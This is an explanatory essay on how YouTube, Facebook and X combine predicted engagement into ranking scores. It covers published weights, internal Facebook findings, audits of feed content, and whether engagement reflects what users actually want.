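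*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes the ranker that chose the videos suggested beside the one playing, which by then had two groups of targets. The engagement targets included clicks and time spent watching, and the satisfaction targets included likes, ratings and dismissals. The engineers used cross-entropy for yes-or-no targets and squared error for quantities. They then multiplied the predictions together, with weights set by hand to get good results on both engagement and satisfaction.

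The paper doesn't include the weights or the exact formula. In a common version, engineers raise each prediction to a power before multiplying them together. Suppose one video has an expected watch time of 10 seconds and a 1% chance of a like, and another has 8 seconds and 2%. If the power on likes is zero, the first video ranks higher. If it is 1, the scores are 0.10 and 0.16, and the second ranks higher. The order changes at a power of about 0.32, and engineers can't tell from the log whether 0.3 or 0.4 is correct.

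Training one network on several targets can make it worse at some of them. YouTube's engineers reduced this problem by dividing part of the network into "experts", small sub-networks that all the targets share. Each target gets its own mixture of the experts' outputs. In live tests, they compared designs with a basic shared network:

| Design | Multiplications per prediction | Time watching recommended videos | Survey ratings |
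|---|---|---|---|
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Larger shared network | 6.1 million | +0.10% | +1.89% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

The basic network also used 3.7 million multiplications, so the experts improved both measures without extra computation. But every design had the same kinds of target, so the tests don't show what YouTube gained by adding satisfaction to watch time. Kumthekar and colleagues warn that better predictions on logged data often failed to improve the live metrics.

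Goodrow's later post describes a different measure, "valued watchtime", which counts only the time viewers spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. YouTube had to collect a new kind of data to use this objective, so it asks some viewers to rate videos in a survey. Because most people never see or answer a survey, YouTube trained a model to predict the answers they would give, and tests it on real answers kept out of the training data.

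The system that Wu and colleagues described in 2024 replaced the scoring formula with a small trained model. This model takes the main ranker's predictions as input, such as the chance of a click, along with facts about the user and the video. Its main target is users' long-term satisfaction with what they watch.

The new model also accounts for people who give up on the list. It scores each video by its lift multiplied by c/(c + a), where c is the chance that someone looking at the video clicks on it and a is the chance that they leave. Suppose video A has a 5% chance of a click, a 5% chance of leaving and a lift of 10, while video B has a 4% chance of a click, a 1% chance of leaving and a lift of 8. If the score were just the chance of a click multiplied by lift, A would rank higher, by 0.50 to 0.32. But B ranks higher under the new formula, by 6.4 to 5, because fewer people leave at B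 before they reach the next video.

The first version raised YouTube's long-term satisfaction metric by 0.21% over the old formula, with an uncertainty range of 0.04% to 0.38%. Adding the refinement raised it by another 0.66%. YouTube first used the system for recommendations beside a playing video, and later on the homepage and in Shorts.

In the most recent account, an interview of 1 September 2026, Beaupré described the objective as long-term user value, which YouTube judges by whether people return and feel that the platform was worthwhile. He said that no single metric measures value well and that YouTube doesn't "want to just assume that all time is valuable", since a viewer may sit through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. He also said that the importance of each signal varies between people, and even for the same person. For example, time spent may matter more on a television,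 and a like more on a phone.

Beaupré also rejected the idea that YouTube pushes long videos. He said the system recommends them because people watch on televisions and want longer videos. That may be true, but a system that rewarded length would look the same from outside. As PPC Land notes, the interview was on YouTube's own channel and included no data to settle the question. Beaupré described what YouTube wants the whole system to achieve, but not the loss functions, the full list of targets or the scoring formula, so an outsider couldn't use his description to work out which of the three tennis videos would come first.

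## Weights that combine predicted actions into one score

Outsiders know much more about how Facebook and X score posts than about how YouTube scores videos. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave Congress a large set of internal documents, and X has published much of its code. Both companies have used a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of an action)

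The score is a weighted sum of the probabilities of all the actions the model predicts, such as a like, a reply or a reshare. The model learns to estimate these probabilities from records of what users did, but people set the weights.

Suppose post A has a 20% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reshare, while post B's chances are 5% and 2%. A like is worth one point.

| Points for a reshare | Post A | Post B |
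|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 |

Post B scores well ahead with a weight of 30 points and well behind with 1.5, even though the posts, the user and the model are the same. Engineers can't tell from the log which weight is right, as with YouTube's hand-set weights.

In YouTube's product of predictions, a tiny chance of one action lowers the whole score, but in a sum, one action can be enough to give a post a high score, as reshares are for B. A negative weight in the sum can also make a likely complaint lower the post's score.

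### From EdgeRank to "meaningful social interactions"

Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes Facebook's earlier formula, EdgeRank, which was in use in 2010 and involved no machine learning. It combined an affinity score, for how much the user wanted to hear from the poster, with a weight for the type of item, and it favoured newer items. Engineers wrote the rules for both numbers by hand. For example, affinity depended partly on whether the user had recently interacted with the poster, and photos got a higher weight than text.

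If the formula is affinity × type weight ÷ age in hours, a sister's six-hour-old photo might score 0.9 × 2 ÷ 6 = 0.30. A colleague's two-hour-old text post might score 0.3 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.15. The older photo ranks first, so the feed was only roughly chronological.

Facebook later replaced EdgeRank with machine learning. The type weights became unnecessary because a model can learn that one user responds to photos and another to events.

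In 2017, Facebook users began to like, comment and reshare less. That December, as Metz reported for CNN Business, Facebook planned a new metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which it launched early in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said publicly that passive viewing was worse for people than contact with friends and family, and that he expected the change to reduce the time they spent on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal documents. Staff feared that users might eventually leave altogether if the decline continued. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams had "never really figured out why metrics declined".

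The documents contain these values for 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Narayanan finds this odd at first, because a model that predicts each user's behaviour should already account for whether she responds more to friends than to brands. He concludes that Facebook was deliberately working against its own engagement predictions in the hope of a long-term benefit that the model couldn't measure.

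Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, date Facebook's weight for emoji reactions to 2017, slightly before MSI. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that a reaction showed a stronger emotional response than a like. "Love" and "angry" reactions had the same weight.

Facebook used MSI both as a scoring formula and as a launch metric. In Narayanan's reconstruction, Facebook ordered the feed by multiplying the weights by predicted probabilities. Hagey and Horwitz describe the points as Facebook's measure of whether the overhaul was succeeding. A team that wanted to reduce reshares would therefore have to justify a drop in the metric Facebook used to judge the team's work.

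### What Facebook's staff found

The change worked by the company's measures. In tests in August 2018, time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Staff also found that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

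In the autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, so Peretti had a motive to complain. But Facebook's own data scientists followed up on his complaint and wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

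People who wrote posts for Facebook had noticed the incentive too. Two researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. An A/B test would largely miss this effect, because a party that becomes more negative publishes the same posts to users in both groups.

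These are the parties' own accounts, and campaigners have reason to blame an algorithm for their tone. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the period begins in autumn 2017, before the change, and covers the Catalan independence crisis. Facebook's spokesman replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. That is a fair reply to the claim that a ranking change caused polarisation, but the data scientists claimed only that the weights helped angry posts spread further.

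The best evidence for the narrower claim comes from tests of a component called "downstream MSI". This component raised a post's score if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing the component for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Hagey and Horwitz don't report by how much.

### The changes of 2020

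Facebook reduced downstream MSI for civic and health posts in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, proposed extending the reduction to posts on other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but said Facebook wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

Facebook also changed the weights. Narayanan found that it cut the value of a reshare from 30 likes to 1.5. By September 2020 an emoji reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) lists other documents about a launch that used the predicted chance of an angry reaction to reduce those reactions' effect on ranking, and a plan to stop counting bullying and engagement bait towards MSI.

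According to Hagey and Horwitz, the 2018 weights gave 30 points only to a "significant" reshare, and five to a reshare without any text. At five points, post A would have scored 0.225 and post B 0.15, so post A would have ranked higher even under the 2018 weights. The cut therefore mattered most for posts that people reshared with added text.

Comments kept their high value, so cutting the value of reshares moved posts that were likely to get comments up the ranking. Suppose post C has a 5% chance of a like, no chance of a reshare and a 1.5% chance of a comment worth 15 points, the bottom of the range for text comments in 2018. Its score is 0.05 + 0.225 = 0.275. With reshares at 30 points, C comes last, behind B at 0.65 and A at 0.35. With reshares at 1.5 points, C comes first, although its score is unchanged. An easy way to get comments is to start an argument, so Narayanan suspects that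 the attempt to fix MSI also backfired. He uses the case to argue that engineers have little control over such systems.

Whether it did backfire is unknown. Few of the leaked documents date from after the first half of 2020, and Narayanan couldn't tell whether Facebook made major changes to the weights after that. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares for political posts, which suggests that the earlier changes had not solved the problem. Facebook doesn't publish its current weights, and Merrill and Oremus report that it often cites the risk of showing manipulators how to exploit the system.

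### X's code from 2023 to May 2026

Twitter, now X, published its recommendation code on 31 March 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes the algorithm as a standard engagement-prediction system of the kind most large platforms use.

*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, which makes a reply worth 27 likes. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* cites an early reading that a reply was worth 27 retweets, twice the value in the first source. Somebody may have confused likes with retweets, or Twitter may have changed the weight. A reply that the tweet's author responded to had a weight of 75, and according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, a report had a weight of about −369.

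Elon Musk, who owns X, had promised to keep the published code up to date. Social Media Today notes that X never updated it.

X published a replacement on 20 January 2026. Its ranking model, Phoenix, is a transformer that X adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by Musk's company xAI. The documentation, xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), describes how the system builds a feed:

1. It collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and searches for others whose embeddings have a high dot product with hers.
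2. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and anything from accounts or with keywords she has muted.
3. Phoenix reads her history of likes, replies, shares and other actions, and predicts how likely she is to take each action on each remaining post.
4. The system computes the weighted sum.
5. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts she doesn't follow.
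6. It sorts the posts, keeps the best and runs a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts.

Phoenix can't compare candidates with each other, so a post gets the same predictions whatever else is in the batch. X therefore needs a separate rule to prevent one author from filling the feed. In Meta's newer system, a video's score also depends on the videos above it in the list.

xAI says the new system has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature". The 2023 version had hundreds of these features, which are inputs that engineers designed for the model. The claim covers only how Phoenix judges relevance. People wrote the rules for everything that happens to a post before and after Phoenix scores it, including the weights.

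The documentation lists 15 predicted actions. Eleven count in a post's favour or are neutral: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, visiting the author's profile, watching a video, expanding a photo, sharing, dwelling on the post and following the author. The other four have negative weights: tapping "not interested", blocking, muting and reporting.

The January release didn't include the values of the weights. PPC Land (2026) also found no training data, no trained model and no code for choosing advertisements, although Musk had promised the advertising code ten days earlier. The documentation described the code as "representative" of the internal model apart from certain optimisations for scale.

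Musk had said there would be a release every four weeks. The release xAI dated 15 May added a small trained version of Phoenix, with two transformer layers, which outsiders could run on their own computers. It also added code for placing advertisements and classifying content. *x-algo* (2026), a developer's study of this release, counts 19 predicted actions, but the release still didn't include the weights used to combine them.

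### The weights X published in August

X finally added them on 13 August 2026. The release also made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, copied out the settings:

| Action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
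| Replying, quoting, sharing by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing through the phone's own menu | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening a link in it | 0.2 |
| Expanding a photo, opening a video, watching a video for long enough, clicking a quoted post | 0.05 each |
| Dwell time | 0.004 |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
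| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234 |

A reply gets an extra 15 points if the person replying and the author follow each other.

To compare these weights with the ones from 2023, it helps to convert both into likes:

| Action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 2 | 2 |
| Reply | 27 | 10, or 40 from a mutual follow |
| Reply that the author responds to | 150 | None listed |
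| Report | −738 | −468 |

The weight of an ordinary reply relative to a like has fallen by almost two thirds. X now favours conversation between people who already know each other, which is roughly what Facebook tried to do with its 2018 adjustments. The comparison between X's old and new weights is approximate, since a different model now makes the predictions and may define the actions differently.

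Much of the coverage focused on the top row. The headline of Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the 40-to-1 ratio between the weights for copying a link and liking. The ratio is correct but easy to misread, because the formula multiplies each weight by the probability of the action. If a post has a 4% chance of a like and a 0.02% chance that the user copies its link, the like adds 0.02 to the score and the copied link adds 0.004. Foreground Digital cites a comment in the source file that the weights reflect both how often people take an action and how much X values it.

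That comment may also explain why muting an author counts against a post nearly twice as much as blocking one. This would be strange if the weights were meant to reflect how annoyed the user was.

Dwell time, by contrast, has a tiny weight that can matter a lot. A guide on Mintlify to the early 2026 code defines dwell time as the expected number of seconds. If the August weight applies to the same quantity, a post with a predicted dwell time of ten seconds gets 0.04 points, the same as from an 8% chance of a like. X's formula may therefore favor long posts more than a list of weights suggests.

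With a negative weight on reports, the system deducts points from a post according to the predicted chance that the next viewer will report it. An actual report affects that chance only through what the model learns from it, so one report doesn't subtract 468 likes from the post.

### Classifiers and filters outside the formula

Some of the most powerful rules are not part of the weighted sum. The system removes a post that fails the spam or violence check, however high its score. According to Foreground Digital, a post must also pass a filter for spam, abuse and similar problems before the system scores it for people who don't follow the author.

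Several of these decisions depend on Grox, a separate service that examines what posts contain. It detects spam, sorts posts into categories and helps enforce X's policies. So although Phoenix learns relevance from behaviour, X still uses content to decide which posts are eligible.

These are also among the least complete parts of the release. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the August code, lists Grox's prompts and some of the rule files as missing. X also replaced several severity cutoffs with the dummy value 9.99, so outsiders can see that a cutoff exists but not how bad a post has to be before it applies. The guide also lists as missing the live model, the advertising auction and the code that builds each user's action history.

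X has offered users a partial substitute. Bell (2026) reported in *X is testing a tool* that people would be able to see whether X had "shadowbanned" their posts, meaning limited their reach without telling them. Anyone who has posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file listing the labels X has applied to their account or posts. A user can learn from the file that she has a label, which she couldn't learn from the code. Researchers would need a great many people to share their files to find out whether X labels one kind of user more than another.

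### What outsiders can conclude from the code

If X really uses the published settings, they have some effects regardless of what Phoenix predicts. The system multiplies the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75, so its score before the multiplication must be a third higher to tie with a post from an account she follows. Videos under ten seconds can't earn the points for watching long enough. A predicted visit to the author's profile adds nothing to a post's score.

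Whether X promotes hostile posts is a different matter. Take a calm explanation and an insult, and score them with the August weights, ignoring all other actions:

| | Explanation | Insult, if 0.2% tap "not interested" | Insult, if 0.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% × 0.5 = 0.050 | 4% × 0.5 = 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 0.5% × 5 = 0.025 | 3% × 5 = 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Not interested | 0.1% × −43.2 = −0.043 | 0.2% × −43.2 = −0.086 | −0.173 |
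| Score | 0.032 | 0.084 | −0.003 |

The insult wins by a wide margin in one case and loses in the other, and the cases differ by two taps per thousand viewers. X's estimate of the tap rate is only in the live model. If most people who dislike an insult scroll past it, the negative weights will do little to lower its score.

This is why the absence of code favouring one political side can't show whether X is biased. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), an expert comment from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (Leibniz-HBI), argues that Musk no longer needs to have his views programmed into the algorithm, because a model trained on engagement learns that anger keeps people on the platform, and populist and right-wing accounts are good at provoking it. This mechanism is plausible and resembles what Facebook's staff described, but the code can't confirm it because the claim is about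 what the model has learned. The small model released in May can't confirm it either, since it may have learned different things from the one that ranks real feeds.

Outsiders also can't be sure that X runs the code it publishes. Some Slashdot readers raised this objection within hours of the August story. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Musk had already promised, on 15 July, to publish X's entire code after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matches. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, told TechCrunch that people can run some of the systems, including the ranker, outside the company. That lets them test what the published code does with a given set of predictions, but not whether X's servers do the same.

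Studying the feed itself avoids both problems. Five days after the August release, Gault (2026) reported in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* on outside research that found X was driving engagement by getting users to fight in the replies. Such findings reveal more about what people see than the weight on a reply does, but they can't show which part of the system is responsible. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had the same limitation and took place in 2023, long before X introduced Phoenix.

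X could close much of this gap by publishing the predicted probabilities, final score and feed position of each post in a random sample of impressions. It wouldn't need to release its model or anyone's history. Researchers could then recompute the scores with the published weights, check whether they match, and measure how much of a hostile post's score comes from predicted replies.

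## Whether engagement measures what users want

If X published every predicted probability, outsiders would learn how the system adds up likes and replies, but not whether a like or a reply shows that somebody wanted the post. Ranking by engagement relies on what economists call revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, rather than stated preferences, which people report when asked.

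### The case for engagement

The argument has three steps:

1. People act on their preferences, so their clicks, viewing and shares show what they prefer.
2. A model can predict those actions.
3. A feed of the items with the most predicted action therefore gives people what they prefer.

The case for using engagement to measure what users want is most convincing when engagement is compared with surveys. Heavy users leave a large record of their behaviour but answer very few surveys. Nobody has to word a question to collect that record, and users can't make themselves look better in it by claiming to love documentaries. Faking months of viewing across millions of accounts is also much harder than faking answers to a questionnaire. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) explains that economists have usually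 trusted revealed preferences more than stated ones, because stated preferences may fail to predict behaviour or may reflect what people think the researcher wants to hear.

A defender of engagement can also point to users' long-term behaviour. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop that included staff from seven major platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. On Twitter, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Returning to an app the next day is a more considered choice than letting the next video play, so it is better evidence of preference than clicks are. But the platforms' normal ranking also used quality scores and other rules, so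 these results only partly support engagement as a measure of what users want.

### Where the argument is weak

Platforms can clearly predict users' actions, but those actions don't reliably show preferences, because they also depend on what the platform displays and where. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes MusicLab, an experiment in which people listened to unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. Which songs became popular varied widely between identical copies of the site, and a song's quality, measured in a group that saw no ranking, predicted its popularity poorly.

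Behavioural data has its own sampling bias. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a small fraction of users often produces most of the engagement, whereas a platform can send a survey to a random sample of users.

Pages can sometimes provoke engagement easily even when it is hard to fake. In 2019, Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular American pages for Black, Christian and Native American audiences. Their main tactic was to repost copied material that had already drawn a lot of engagement, so real likes rewarded copying.

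### Two selves in one person

A deeper problem is that people sometimes choose things they would rather not have chosen. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. If the guest had been eating salad, the host could more safely assume they wanted more.

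Their model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only what the reflective self gets as real value. The platform wants to make users happy but sees only how long they stay. Four numbers describe a session:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she still wants more.
- **W** is what she could have got from spending that time elsewhere.
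- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self wants another. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.
- **p** is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, who then goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The expected number of items in a session is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), where the first term is the number she wants and the second is the overrun. The expected value of the session is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), because she gains v − W on each item she wants and loses W on each item in the overrun. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app, so she stays away if this value is negative.

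Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.9, so she wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each.

| Feed | p | Items watched | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds her interest for longer (q = 0.929) | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Too moreish | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Engagement rises by 40% whether the platform holds the user's interest for longer or makes the feed more moreish, and the platform can't tell which happened from session lengths alone. She gains 2 in the first case and loses 4 in the second. If the platform keeps raising the moreishness, p, engagement keeps rising until p reaches 0.9, when she would expect to lose 9 from overrunning and so deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero value.

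Some moreishness can be worth having, because gripping videos are often better. If v rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 rise in p, her value peaks at 9.7 when p is about 0.68 and she watches 12 items. A platform that maximised engagement would raise p to about 0.93, where she watches 24 items and again gets nothing out of it.

Engagement can be a poor measure of what users want even when they don't act on impulse. A series of ten instructional videos may keep someone watching longer than one short video that would have solved her problem. But if nothing in the catalogue strongly tempts users to keep going and all the items are about equally valuable, the feed with the most engagement is close to the best one for the user.

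This argument is theoretical, and it assumes that people's later reflections matter more than their preferences in the moment. Someone who enjoys an hour of lawnmower racing and feels guilty afterwards may have been right to enjoy it. There is evidence that the two often conflict, however. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people often regretted scrolling through feeds but rarely regretted messaging or posting. An analysis of more than 34,000 smartphone screenshots found that about 60% of sessions drifted from their original purpose, and that people regretted these sessions most.

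### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when a government tries to use them for control. The usual short version is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In a recommender, this can happen through what the system selects and through what creators make in response.

Suppose a catalogue has 1,000 videos. For 980 of them, watch times are spread evenly between 0 and 60 seconds and match what viewers would later say the videos were worth. The other 20 hold people for 90 seconds with false promises and are worth nothing. Across the catalogue, the correlation between watch time and worth is 0.77, so an analyst would call watch time a good proxy. But a feed of the 20 videos with the longest watch times would contain only the worthless ones.

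Now suppose creators notice, and the number of videos using tricks grows to 200 of the 1,000. The correlation falls to −0.09. Watch time is now useless as a guide to the whole catalogue, although the company still measures it the same way.

Facebook's internal research found something like the selection effect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, users were less likely to call posts with very high reach "good for the world" and more likely to call them "bad for the world", especially posts in the top 1% or 2% by reach. Many workshop participants had also found that quality scores fell as predicted engagement rose, particularly for political and health content. The pattern isn't universal, and it is hard to measure from posts that a ranker has already selected.

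Platforms respond with further rules, which can also limit the reach of useful posts. Facebook penalises "engagement bait", posts that ask outright for likes or comments. *How to Avoid Lower Priority for Smoking Cessation Support Content on Facebook* found that posts helping people to stop smoking reached significantly fewer of a page's fans when they used such techniques.

### The audit of Twitter's ranking

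In February 2023, Milli and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether people want what an engagement-based feed shows them. Working without Twitter's help, they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed while an overlay temporarily hid them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed.

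Each participant then read both sets shuffled together. For every tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, and how it made them feel about each side. The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the newest-first one in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings vary within the newest-first feed.

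| Outcome | Difference in the ranked feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of her own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
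| Wanting such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

All these differences are statistically significant, and labels from GPT-4 gave similar results for the tweets' contents. Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards opponents, compared with 38%.

Readers felt slightly happier with the ranked feed, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings keep people coming back.

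People said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, by 0.06, and the ranking did worse only on political tweets. This result is more favourable to Twitter than summaries of the study often imply, but the gain is tiny for a system that causes people to use Twitter so much more.

The two feeds differed in more than their objective, as did those in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they judged about twenty tweets one by one, which is different from scrolling past them.

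Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on participants' stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

Most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking her own side. Tweets attacking the other side remained about as common. Twitter's ranking had shown people more from their opponents than the newest-first feed did (16% of political tweets, compared with 11%). Ranking by stated preference could therefore strengthen echo chambers.

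The extra exposure to the reader's own side may be avoidable. Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so many were tied. When the researchers broke ties by whether a tweet was hostile, hostility fell greatly and readers saw no more from their own side. The researchers were also choosing from a very small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side.

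### Likes against replies

One reply to such findings is that engagement includes deliberate actions as well as reflexes. Participants in the 2024 workshop generally found that actions requiring effort or intention, such as bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a longer comment, were better signs that a user would keep returning. A platform could therefore still rank by engagement but give those actions more weight.

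A newer test on X suggests that effort is the wrong criterion. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as caring for others, tradition and following rules. A language model trained on human ratings labelled the values expressed in posts from accounts these users followed. The researchers then checked which of these posts X promoted to the "For you" feed. Using only posts from followed accounts avoided the complication of posts by strangers.

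The study measured how closely two rankings of values matched, from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The values expressed in posts available from followed accounts scored 0.30 against users' own values. The values that X's ranking amplified scored −0.15, so the ranking tended to favour posts expressing values that the user held less strongly. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the score was again negative for Democrats (about −0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans.

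Participants' own actions offered a possible explanation:

| Action | Match with values, Democrats | Match with values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Replying to a post takes more effort than liking it, but people often reply because they disagree. Twitter's 2023 code still gave replies far more weight than likes. If Democrats argue with posts they dislike and X responds by showing them more such posts, the mismatch between what they see and what they want could keep growing.

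Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested this mechanism causally. They also have little evidence on replies, which made up only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 actions they recorded from 149 people over 24 hours. Values are also an indirect measure of what people want to read, since someone who cares deeply about nature may use X for football.

### Can people say what they want?

Defenders of engagement can also question how reliable stated preferences are. Workshop participants reported that people's answers to "Does this post make you angry?" differed significantly from their answers about whether it would make other people angry. People may also forget or oversimplify their interests. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. For 77% of the readers, the stated interests included the category they clicked most, but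 the lists missed much of the variety in what people read.

The desire to look good probably explains little of why people in the Twitter audit said they did not want angry posts. The same people readily asked for posts attacking their political opponents, which respondents trying to look fair-minded would also have turned down.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this bias by having 20 young adults choose news for a fictional person instead of themselves. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The feeds they built for the fictional person had better sources than an engagement-maximising feed. The study can't show how common the gap between stated preferences and engagement is, because the researchers excluded people who didn't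 have it.

The argument that engagement fails to measure what users want would be more persuasive if people watched what they said they wanted once a feed offered it. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this on YouTube Shorts with a browser extension that asks people about their preferences as they scroll, then adds and removes videos and simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's own recommendations. Fifteen people took part for ten days, some with the full system and some with a version they had to operate themselves.

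| | Full system | Self-operated version |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted videos, share of the feed | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Wanted videos, share of watch time | 58.7% | 21.0% |

People with the full system watched the videos they had asked for. In the other column, wanted videos took up almost the same share of watch time as of the feed. Watch time therefore barely distinguished them from other videos, and a ranker trained on it would have had little signal to show more of them. The groups were tiny, though, and the full system's questions may have changed how people watched.

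### What long-run use can show

Platforms also check whether people keep coming back, which guards against some of these errors. Facebook once removed several quality scores, including those for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users after a month, but was less active than them after two years. Tests that decide whether to launch a change typically run for one or two weeks, so they would have favoured removing the scores.

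Long-run use can reveal that a feed has become too moreish, because people whose time is worth more leave first. Suppose the two-selves example had a second user, whose time is worth 1.2 per item. She gets a value of 3 from the original feed but would get −1.8 from the version with a p of 0.8, so she leaves. The platform then sees longer sessions but fewer users, which Kleinberg and colleagues suggest treating as a warning. The first user keeps returning even though her value has fallen from 5 to 1, so her return shows only that using the app is better for her than not using it.

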